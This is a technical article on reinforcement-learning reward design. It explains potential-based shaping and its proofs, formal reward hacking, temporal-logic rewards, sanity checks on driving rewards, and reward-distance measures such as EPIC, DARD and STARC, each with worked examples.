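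A lower discount factor can work better for some tasks. Seo and colleagues found that γ = 0.97 helped their humanoids learn to follow a commanded speed, while 0.99 worked better for copying long human movements such as a dance. When a robot's speed error can be measured within a fraction of a second, a short horizon discards little useful information and makes the returns easier to estimate.

### Fitting a formula to the native reward

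*SINDy-RL* fits polynomials to recorded rewards. These polynomials were stable for the swimmer but not for the cylinder.

The swimmer's native reward is the forward velocity of its body, which the controller cannot observe. The controller can observe the velocity of the tip of the front segment, and the fitted reward was approximately equal to it. The two velocities differ from moment to moment as the swimmer bends, so the surrogate can be inaccurate over a single stroke. But the tip cannot get further ahead of the body than the body's own length, so over a long run the two totals must be almost equal. This leaves a policy little room to score well on the surrogate without moving forward. The best swimmer trained with this reward and a learned model of the dynamics scored nearly 30% higher than the best one trained in the full simulation, with a fiftieth of the simulated experience.

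No comparable relationship keeps the cylinder's reward accurate. The controller rotates a cylinder in a flowing fluid to reduce drag, but it observes only the lift and its rate of change. The first polynomial was fitted to data gathered under arbitrary rotations. It matched the true reward poorly once the trained controller produced different flows, and in some regions it predicted unrealistically high drag. Refitting on data from the current controller improved the match and substantially changed how the predicted drag depended on lift. But each refit also changed the objective the controller was being trained on.

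*SINDy-RL* suggests that the fitted formula may also have affected the style of control. In the later fits, strong rotation greatly widened the region of low predicted drag, and the final policy switched between full rotation in one direction and the other. By the native measure, that policy still cut drag by 8.7%, compared with 8.9% for the best controller trained directly in the simulator, and it needed about a twentieth of the simulated experience.

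Results varied widely between training runs, however. After 13,000 interactions with the full simulation, the better half of the 20 controllers outperformed the best directly trained one, and some had cut drag by 11%, but the worst quarter performed poorly. *SINDy-RL* attributes the failures mainly to learned dynamics that drifted from the real flow and produced misleading rewards, made worse by unlucky starting weights in the policy network. A fitted reward can be unreliable when a learned model supplies states that the real system would never reach.

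## Which training rewards provably leave the best behaviour unchanged?

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that one way of adding guidance to the native reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. At each step, the training reward is the native reward plus the discounted potential of the new state, minus the potential of the old one. The best policies for this training reward are the same as those for the native reward alone, whatever potentials the designer chose. Clipping, discounting and fitted formulas, by contrast, can all change which policy earns the most reward. The proof does not cover how quickly training finds the best policies, or whether it finds them at all.

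### A bonus for approaching the goal

The best-known failure of a simpler bonus comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained a controller to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the controller for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and incurring no penalty on the rest.

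A loop of three states can reproduce the problem. The controller moves from A to B and from B to C. At C it can either enter the goal, which ends the run, or return to A. The native reward is 10 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The designer then adds a bonus of 2 for each step towards the goal. Starting from A, the direct route earns 2 + 1.8 + 0.81 × 12 = 13.5. Circling forever earns 3.8 on the first lap and 3.8/(1 − 0.9³) = 14.0 in total, so circling becomes the best policy.

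Suppose the designer instead adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where the potential Φ is 0 at A, 2 at B, 4 at C and 0 at the goal. This adds 1.8 for A to B, 1.6 for B to C, and −4 for leaving C in either direction.

| Start and route | Native reward | With the bonus of 2 | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | 8.1 | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| A, circling | 0 | 14.0 | 0 |
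| B, direct | 9 | 12.8 | 7 |
| B, circling | 0 | 13.4 | −2 |

The potential lowers both returns from B by 2 and leaves both returns from A unchanged. In each case, the difference is the potential of the starting state.

### The proof

The same thing happens in every environment. Over a run that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the shaping rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

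where t runs from 0 to T − 1. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Only the first and last potentials remain. If the run continues indefinitely, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state but not on the policy. Every policy's return from that start therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

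Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. A policy that falls one point short of the best under the native reward still falls one point short under the shaped reward.

The slides also give a proof that works one decision at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

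Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, turns this into the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the best action does not change.

Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop must sum to zero, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain. With discounting, a single lap need not sum to zero. In the example, one lap from B adds up to 1.6 − 3.6 + 1.46 = −0.54. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that loops earn no shaping reward. Some steps in a loop may earn a positive amount, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping, because every policy from the same start gets the same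 total.

### In what sense only potentials are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward does not have the potential form, then for some environment and native reward, no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it. This does not imply that such a reward does harm in every environment. *Robusta* (2021) reproduces the full theorem.

In the three-state loop, for example, where the goal is worth 10, the bonus for approaching the goal makes circling optimal only if it exceeds about 1.88. A designer who knows the goal's value can therefore safely use a bonus of 1. If the goal were worth 5, the limit would be about 0.94, and the same bonus would make circling optimal.

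Partial knowledge of the environment may not help the designer much. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) considers a designer who knows which transitions between states are possible, but not how likely they are or what the native reward is. If different actions can lead to the different possible next states, terms derived from bounded potentials are still the only additions to the reward that leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment consistent with that knowledge.

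Many hand-written bonuses are outside the safe class. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, distinguishes two common kinds. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can make a worse route preferable. A bonus given at every step is riskier when runs can end early, because it favours longer runs, as in the earlier example of the robot that stands still.

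The proof allows any potential, but Ng and colleagues recommend one that approximates the best achievable return from each state. In the loop, these returns are 8.1, 9 and 10. Using them as potentials gives every correct step a shaped reward of 0 and turning back at C a shaped reward of −2.71, so a controller that considers only its next reward acts optimally. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that used this property to train a cart-pole controller with a discount factor of zero. The potential came from returns estimated in simulation, and less accurate estimates required a higher discount factor.

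Designers usually have to guess these returns. One of the 1999 experiments used a grid in which each step earns a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected return from the current position.

### When a run ends

The last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), does not vanish if a run stops after a finite number of steps. It depends on where the run stops, and therefore on the policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a simple counterexample. From a state with a potential of 0, one action leads to a goal with a native reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Another leads to a goal with a native reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the goal with no native reward earns the larger shaped reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99,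 or about 0.1.

The designer can fix this by setting the potential to zero in the state where a run ends. If another run passes through that state without stopping, the designer can use the original potential there. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward to zero on the final step instead, but this fails because the potentials of the states just before the goals can cause the same distortion.

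A time limit can also end a run, in any state, and the size of the leftover term then depends on the discount factor. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies navigation tasks that stop after 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, the leftover is at most 3.9% of the largest potential. After 1,000 steps, it would be about 0.004% with γ = 0.99 and 37% with γ = 0.999. Setting the final potential to zero also removes the leftover at a time limit, but a controller that does not observe the time cannot predict the resulting jump in reward.

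### The same best policy can be harder to learn

Setting the potential to zero at the end of a run preserves the best policy but can mislead a controller during training. In one of the navigation tasks, the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Lava also ends the run, so its potential is 0 too. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns a shaping reward of about 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5. The discounted shaping rewards over a whole run add up to 1 in both cases, so only the native reward distinguishes success from death. But an untrained controller receives the immediate reward for stepping into the lava long before it learns what it gave up by doing so.

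Adding 1 to the potential of every state except the final ones leaves the best policy unchanged and makes the lava step earn −0.5. Ordinary steps lose only 0.01. But the step into the goal also loses 1, so this version is not necessarily easier to learn from.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why such a constant matters. For a learner that keeps a table of estimated returns, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as adding the potentials to the initial estimates. Learners trained either way make the same updates and, under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, behave identically. Raising every potential therefore makes untried actions look better and encourages exploration, much as the small penalty for hunger did in the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld. The equivalence extends to some related methods, but *A Unified Framework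 for Dynamic Reward Shaping* warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a poor potential can steer exploration away from useful states and slow learning without limit, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee still holds if the designer improves the potential during training. The sum still cancels as long as each step subtracts the same potential that the previous step added. The guarantee does not cover every reward that changes over time. For example, it does not cover the growing penalties used for the humanoids and the drone.

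A 2015 method was meant to convert any reward into potential form. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) found that the conversion preserves an optimal choice for the first action of a run, but later actions may be suboptimal under the native reward.

### Potentials on a running humanoid

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used gridworlds or other small systems and found that it sped up learning. Jeon and colleagues tested it on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, controlling ten leg joints with the arms fixed. Their baseline reward favoured following commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds, and penalised effort, jerky motion, reaching joint limits and falling. They then added three common guidance terms, which favour an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs.

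Jeon and colleagues compared three versions of the reward. The first gave the robot these terms directly at every step. The second used the same terms as potentials, which rewarded the robot for improving them. The third used only the baseline reward. After tuning the weights for both kinds of guidance, they trained each version ten times with PPO and compared the results on the baseline reward alone. Each run simulated 4,096 robots in parallel and converged in about 30 minutes.

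All three versions reached similar scores. The potentials led to slightly higher scores slightly sooner, but they made the results much more consistent. The variance between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct terms and 2.025 with the baseline alone.

The robots trained on the baseline reward alone ran with their legs turned inward and often fell during turns. Both kinds of guidance corrected this. The potentials also raised the baseline score slightly, so the inward gait was probably a poor solution that training settled on, rather than the gait that scores best on the baseline reward.

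Direct terms affected the final behaviour more than potentials did. Robots trained with direct terms ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the suggested 0.6, compared with 0.639 metres for those trained with potentials. The direct version followed the commanded speeds most closely but had a lower baseline score, because that score also includes the penalties.

Potentials and direct rewards differed most when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each guidance term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potentials produced similar results over most of this range. With large direct weights, the robot satisfied the guidance at the expense of the baseline reward. The torso term reduced that reward the most, because a running body naturally leans and sways. These results match the theory that a potential's weight does not affect the best policy. They suggest that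 potentials save tuning effort more than training time. The evidence comes from one simulated robot and one algorithm.

Jeon and colleagues found that training with the form the theorem requires, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), was unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for the shaping reward and kept γ = 0.99 in the learning algorithm. Under the exact form, a robot that improves its potential from 0.995 to 1 is penalised, because it receives 0.99 − 0.995 = −0.005. The modified form adds a direct bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which is 1% of the potential. The best behaviour is then no longer guaranteed to stay the same, but the bias is much smaller than if the potential were added directly at full weight.

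### Other changes that preserve the best policy

When the environment is known, reward changes besides potential-based shaping can leave the best behaviour unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward that leave various results of training unaffected. The simplest is multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

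Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes also leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that the action's average reward stays the same. Suppose a robot's push moves a box 80% of the time and earns a reward of 10 only when the box moves. A reward of 8 for every push, whether or not the box moves, gives the same average.

The complete class of harmless changes is larger. A new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when some function Ψ, which assigns a number to each state, satisfies

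E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for all the actions that are optimal under the old reward and for no others. Ψ gives the best achievable return under the new reward R₂. With Ψ = 0, for instance, R₂ could be 0 for every optimal action and −1 for every other action. This doesn't help a designer much, because writing such a reward requires knowing the optimal actions already. A potential requires no such knowledge.

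The catalogue also shows that a change that is harmless for one algorithm may matter for another. Some algorithms maximise reward plus a bonus for varied actions, and their policies stay the same under potentials and redistribution but not under scaling. For example, if two actions' returns differ by 1, such a policy might pick the better one 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88%.

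Redistribution is also unsafe if the environment changes. If the push succeeds only 20% of the time on the real robot, the original reward averages 2 per push, but the redistributed reward still averages 8. More generally, a theorem in the catalogue shows that a redistributed reward that is equivalent in the simulator can have any average for actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in the real environment. Potentials do not have this problem, because the proof that they leave the best behaviour unchanged does not depend on the dynamics.

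### When a surrogate ranks every pair of policies safely

Preserving the best policy may not be enough, since training often stops at a worse one. A stricter requirement is that improving the surrogate return should never lower the native return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a pair of rewards as hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

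J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A tie under one reward does not count as a disagreement.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. A surrogate that gives no points for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot only decides which rooms to clean. A surrogate that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

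Even the first surrogate is hackable if policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first policy has the higher surrogate return (0.5 against 0) but the lower true return (0.5 against 1).

The main theorem shows that this is typical. It assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current transition. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that one's. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in the set the same return, then they rank the set's policies identically.

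The proof uses the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so policies with equal returns lie on a flat surface in the space of occupancy measures. If the surfaces for two rewards are not parallel, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set of policies contains a policy with that change. To rule this out, the surfaces must be parallel and both returns must increase in the same direction.

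The abstract of the 2022 paper states more loosely that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This omits pairs with identical rankings, such as a reward and twice that reward, or a native reward with and without a potential.

The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered, meaning all those whose return is within any fixed positive distance of the best. It also applies to the set of all policies that strongly favour one action in each state but retain some randomness. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable surrogate that ranks them differently from the native reward and still distinguishes between some of them. The set of all deterministic policies is one such set, because the number of states and actions is finite.

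The theorem as stated does not cover robots with continuous positions and speeds, and it may not cover neural networks with too few adjustable weights to represent every small change in behaviour. Even where the theorem applies, a hackable surrogate need not lead to bad results. The definition of hackable counts every disagreement between the two rewards about which policy is better, even when the policy with the higher native return has such a low surrogate return that training would never reach it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding standard that compares the trained policy with a base policy.

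### Rewards for temporal-logic goals

Linear temporal logic precisely expresses control goals about the order of events over unlimited time, such as "keep returning to the charger and never enter the stairwell". *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) defines the logic's two main operators, "eventually" and "always". "Always eventually at the charger" means that the robot visits the charger infinitely often. The native score is the probability that a run satisfies the whole formula.

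A designer turns such a formula into a reward by first converting it into an automaton, a machine that reads the run and tracks progress. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has two deterministic parts connected by optional jumps. A run satisfies the formula if the automaton can pass through its accepting states infinitely often. The controller observes the automaton's state along with the robot's.

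*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) rewards the controller only in accepting states and uses two discount factors:

- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B.
- In any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is larger than γ_B.

With γ = 1, a run that keeps visiting accepting states forever earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. A run that visits them n times and then never again earns 1 − γ_Bⁿ, which approaches 0 as γ_B approaches 1. The expected return therefore approaches the probability of satisfying the goal. The controller can learn from this reward without first identifying the groups of states that the system can never leave, which an exact calculation would require.

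At any fixed setting below 1, both discount factors introduce errors. If k ordinary steps separate the visits, a run that satisfies the goal earns

(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_Bγᵏ)

from its first visit. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, a robot that reaches the charger every 10 steps earns 0.92, and one that reaches it every 100 steps earns 0.51. Both satisfy the goal with certainty. A third policy that gets stuck before its first visit 40% of the time, but otherwise returns every 10 steps, earns about 0.55. Training would prefer it to the slower robot that never fails.

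Setting γ to 1 removes this preference for frequent visits. The usual convergence guarantees require γ below 1, but *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) addresses the case of γ = 1 for methods that compute returns from a known model. The error from γ_B remains even when γ = 1. With γ_B = 0.99, a policy that visits the charger 100 times and then never again earns 0.63, even though it fails the goal.

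Raising γ_B to 0.9999 reduces that figure to 0.01. But if γ is also 0.9999, the reliable robot that returns every 100 steps earns only 0.01 as well. The surrogate recovers the satisfaction probability only if γ approaches 1 faster than γ_B. In a finite environment, the best policy for the surrogate is also best for the goal when the settings are close enough to 1, but how close depends on the environment. Higher settings also make learning harder, because each visit earns only 1 − γ_B and the controller has to account for rewards much further ahead.

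## How can a training reward be checked before any controller is trained on it?

Most hand-written rewards don't belong to the classes proven to leave the best behaviour unchanged, so a designer has to check them in other ways. In the simplest checks, the designer imagines a few runs, adds up the reward for each, and sees whether the best run scores highest. Other checks measure how far the surrogate reward is from the native one, or how often it ranks runs the same way a person does.

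### Eight sanity checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight checks and applies them to published rewards for self-driving cars. A reward that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour with no guarantee that the guidance is harmless | A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian |
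| 2. Preference order | People agree that one run is better, but the other earns more | A drive that ends in a crash earns more than staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Risks that people would refuse raise the average return | Driving pays off even with frequent crashes |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained controllers share a bad habit that earns reward | A car circles to collect the reward for progress again and again |
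| 5. Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome that people care about | Passenger comfort |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward to improve one learner's results | Weights tuned until the car drove well |
| 8. Incomplete description | The write-up omits part of the problem | No time step or discount factor |

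A designer who suspects a loophole in the reward before training can compare the return of a run that uses it with the return of the same run without it. Designers usually discover loopholes only after training, when a controller has found one.

Adding a missing attribute can be harder than noticing its absence. Knox and colleagues tried to write a term for progress and began with the share of the route completed. Under that term, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. They would prefer the second car for their own commutes. Choosing weights is also difficult, because comfort, time and injury are measured in different units. They suggest expressing everything in money, as the US Department of Transportation already does for the risk of death, valuing a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

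The survey covered 19 publications, 10 of which Knox and colleagues examined closely. They were confident that 13 of the 19 used shaping, and two more arguably did. Of the 13, eight were among those examined closely, and none of these eight separated the shaping from the reward that defined the task or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, and the researchers behind the other nine had to supply details by correspondence. Eight of the 10 teams explained how they arrived at their reward, and all eight had used trial and error.

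Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement when a paper does not state its true objective. The checks on preference order and risk are less open to dispute, and most of the rewards failed those too.

### Does a crash earn more than staying parked?

The preference test compares two runs that almost everyone would rank the same way. In one, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space.

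One of the rewards in the survey comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Δd is the distance gained along the route in metres, and Δv is the change in speed in kilometres per hour. Δc is the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in the share of the car that overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane, respectively. Suppose a car on a 1 km route reaches 60 km/h, then swerves fully into the opposite lane at the halfway point and is wrecked. It earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. Its total is about 501, compared with 0 for the parked car.

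A different route length would not change the order, because the crashing car always earns about one point more than the number of metres it covers. The penalty for a wreck would have to rise from 0.00002 to more than 501 to reverse the order on this route.

Nine of the 10 rewards allowed this calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The calculation ignores discounting, which Knox and colleagues treat as an aid to learning rather than part of the task.

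### How much risk does the reward make worthwhile?

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still make reckless driving pay. To test for this, the designer finds the break-even point, which is the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

One of the two rewards that passed the preference test trains a car to cross an intersection. It gives −0.01 per 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for a successful crossing. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, and that a car that never moves waits until the 20-second limit.

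| Run | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 − 10 = −10.1 |
| Never moves | 100 | −1 |
| Crosses successfully | 20 | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 |

The break-even probability of crossing without a crash is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. Driving therefore earns more reward than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six, or one collision every 0.11 km.

The other reward that passed breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that even drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States travel about 2,000 times as far between collisions. The comparison is rough, since intersections are more dangerous than most stretches of road and the human figures count only collisions reported to the police. But the gap is large enough to allow for a lot of error.

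A larger collision penalty would correct the intersection reward's break-even point. A rate of 2,000 km per collision means about 100,000 successful crossings for each crash, so the penalty would have to be about 180,000 for the reward to break even there. An untrained car crashes so often that, with a penalty this large, it could learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves, much like the schedules for the humanoids and the drone.

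### EPIC: measuring the distance between two rewards

Arithmetic tests cover only the runs a designer thinks of. If the native reward is available for every step, the designer can also compare it with the surrogate over thousands of steps. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because two rewards can differ by a scale factor or a potential-based shaping term and still have the same best policies.

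Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both differences, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average E is over a random action A and two random states, S and S′, chosen independently. The formula subtracts the average reward for steps that leave s and adds the discounted average for steps that leave s′. Any potential in the reward also appears in these averages with the opposite sign, so it cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of steps and turns it into a distance:

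D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC is a pseudometric rather than a true metric because two different rewards can be at distance 0.

For example, suppose a robot is either at its charger or away from it, γ is 0.9, and the four possible kinds of step are equally common. One reward gives 1 for every step that ends at the charger, another gives 1 for every step that starts there, and a third gives 1 only for arriving from elsewhere. The table shows each reward before and after conversion.

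| Step | Ends at charger | Starts at charger | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.45 | 0 → −0.275 |
| Arrives | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.45 | 1 → 0.275 |
| Leaves | 0 → −0.5 | 1 → −0.45 | 0 → 0.225 |
| Stays at charger | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.45 | 0 → −0.225 |

Before conversion, the "ends" and "starts" rewards are uncorrelated, while the "ends" and "arrives" rewards have a correlation of 0.58. After conversion, the "starts" reward is exactly 0.9 times the "ends" reward, so the distance between them is 0, while the distance between "arrives" and "ends" is 0.67. These distances match the behaviour that each reward favours, since the robot should stay at the charger under "ends" and "starts" but keep leaving and coming back under "arrives".

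Gleave and colleagues proved that training perfectly on one reward instead of another costs at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

in return under the other reward. ‖R‖ is the size of that reward, and K is larger if the sample under-represents the steps that the two best policies take. The limit shrinks to zero with the distance, but it is very loose. For the "arrives" reward it runs into the hundreds, although a robot that starts away from the charger loses only 4.7 of a possible 10 points. EPIC is therefore more useful for ranking candidate rewards than for guaranteeing a result.

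Measuring the distance between two rewards can also reveal differences that training in a single environment would miss. In one gridworld, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.27 between two rewards that had the same best path when every move succeeded. If the agent could slip, the best policy for one of the rewards accepted a small penalty to stay away from a cliff.

### The sample of steps can hide a flaw

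Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which a simulated robot must go around a wall to reach a goal. They measured the distance from the native reward to several others, using steps from a robot that moved at random, from an expert, and from a mix of both. They then trained new controllers on each reward.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Native return after training |
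|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The four learned rewards ranked in the same order by distance in every sample, and controllers trained on the rewards with smaller distances performed much better. The distances also predicted which rewards would do well in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

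The "Mirage" reward is identical to the native one except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The random robot rarely got that far and the expert had no reason to go there, so the reward looked nearly perfect on both samples. The mixture exposed the flaw because the expert's moves took the robot around the wall and the random ones took it away from the goal. Training on "Mirage" was about as bad as training on the worst learned reward.

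The mathematical guarantee still holds in this case, but K is enormous if the sample almost never includes the steps that a controller trained on "Mirage" would take. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a wide range of plausible steps. However, they had built the flaw themselves, and a designer checking an ordinary reward would not know which steps would reveal one.

### DARD and STARC

EPIC pairs states at random, so its averages include impossible steps, such as a robot teleporting across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, addressed this with DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance). It uses a model of the environment to choose the next states, and its standard form is

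R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where the model predicts S′ from s and S″ from s′. The last term can still pair states that do not quite follow one another, but they are much closer to possible steps than EPIC's random pairs.

To show the difference, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that matched a shaped version of the native reward on possible steps and returned random noise on impossible ones. The noise cannot affect training, because no controller takes those steps. In a task of avoiding bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between this reward and the native one was 0.64, almost as large as for an unrelated reward, while the DARD distance was 0.

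They also compared two learned rewards for Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. Controllers trained on them earned native returns of 82.3 and 32.8. EPIC placed the worse reward slightly closer to the native one, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the better reward. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the better reward and 0.064 for the worse, but this small difference gave little indication of how much worse the second controller would be.

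There is no proof that a small DARD distance means a small loss. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD poorly suited to tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards, such as the negative distance to a goal. Many control tasks are of this kind. Neighbouring steps in them have almost the same reward, so small errors in a learned reward can dominate the comparison.

The strongest guarantees come from a family of distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced. These distances ignore potentials and scale, and also the redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes. One version uses the standard form

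E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the state that follows s and a, and V is the return from a state under some fixed policy, such as random actions. It then scales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. If a change of policy does not lower the surrogate return, the native return can fall by at most a constant times the distance times the range of possible native returns. This limit holds for every pair of policies, so it applies even when training stops early. For any distance above zero, some such change also lowers the native return by at least a smaller constant times the same distance and range. EPIC guarantees no such minimum loss, and its upper limit depends on the size of the reward numbers, which can be far larger than the range of returns a controller can achieve.

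Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. The correlation depends heavily on the details of the calculation, and was only 0.052 for a variant of EPIC that measured size and distance differently.

The guarantees apply to exact distances in finite environments. In Reacher, which is continuous, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances by sampling. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the native reward and a version of it with an added potential, although the true distance is 0. Their estimates of the distance from the native reward were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated native reward. These estimates put the rewards in the right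 order, but a designer who saw only the 0.90 could not tell that the two rewards were equivalent.

### Agreement with a person's ranking

All three distances require a reward to compare with at every step. A native score that covers only whole runs cannot provide one, and neither can a goal that exists only in someone's head. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's judgement instead. The person ranks some runs, the returns give a second ranking of the same runs, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two agree:

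σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

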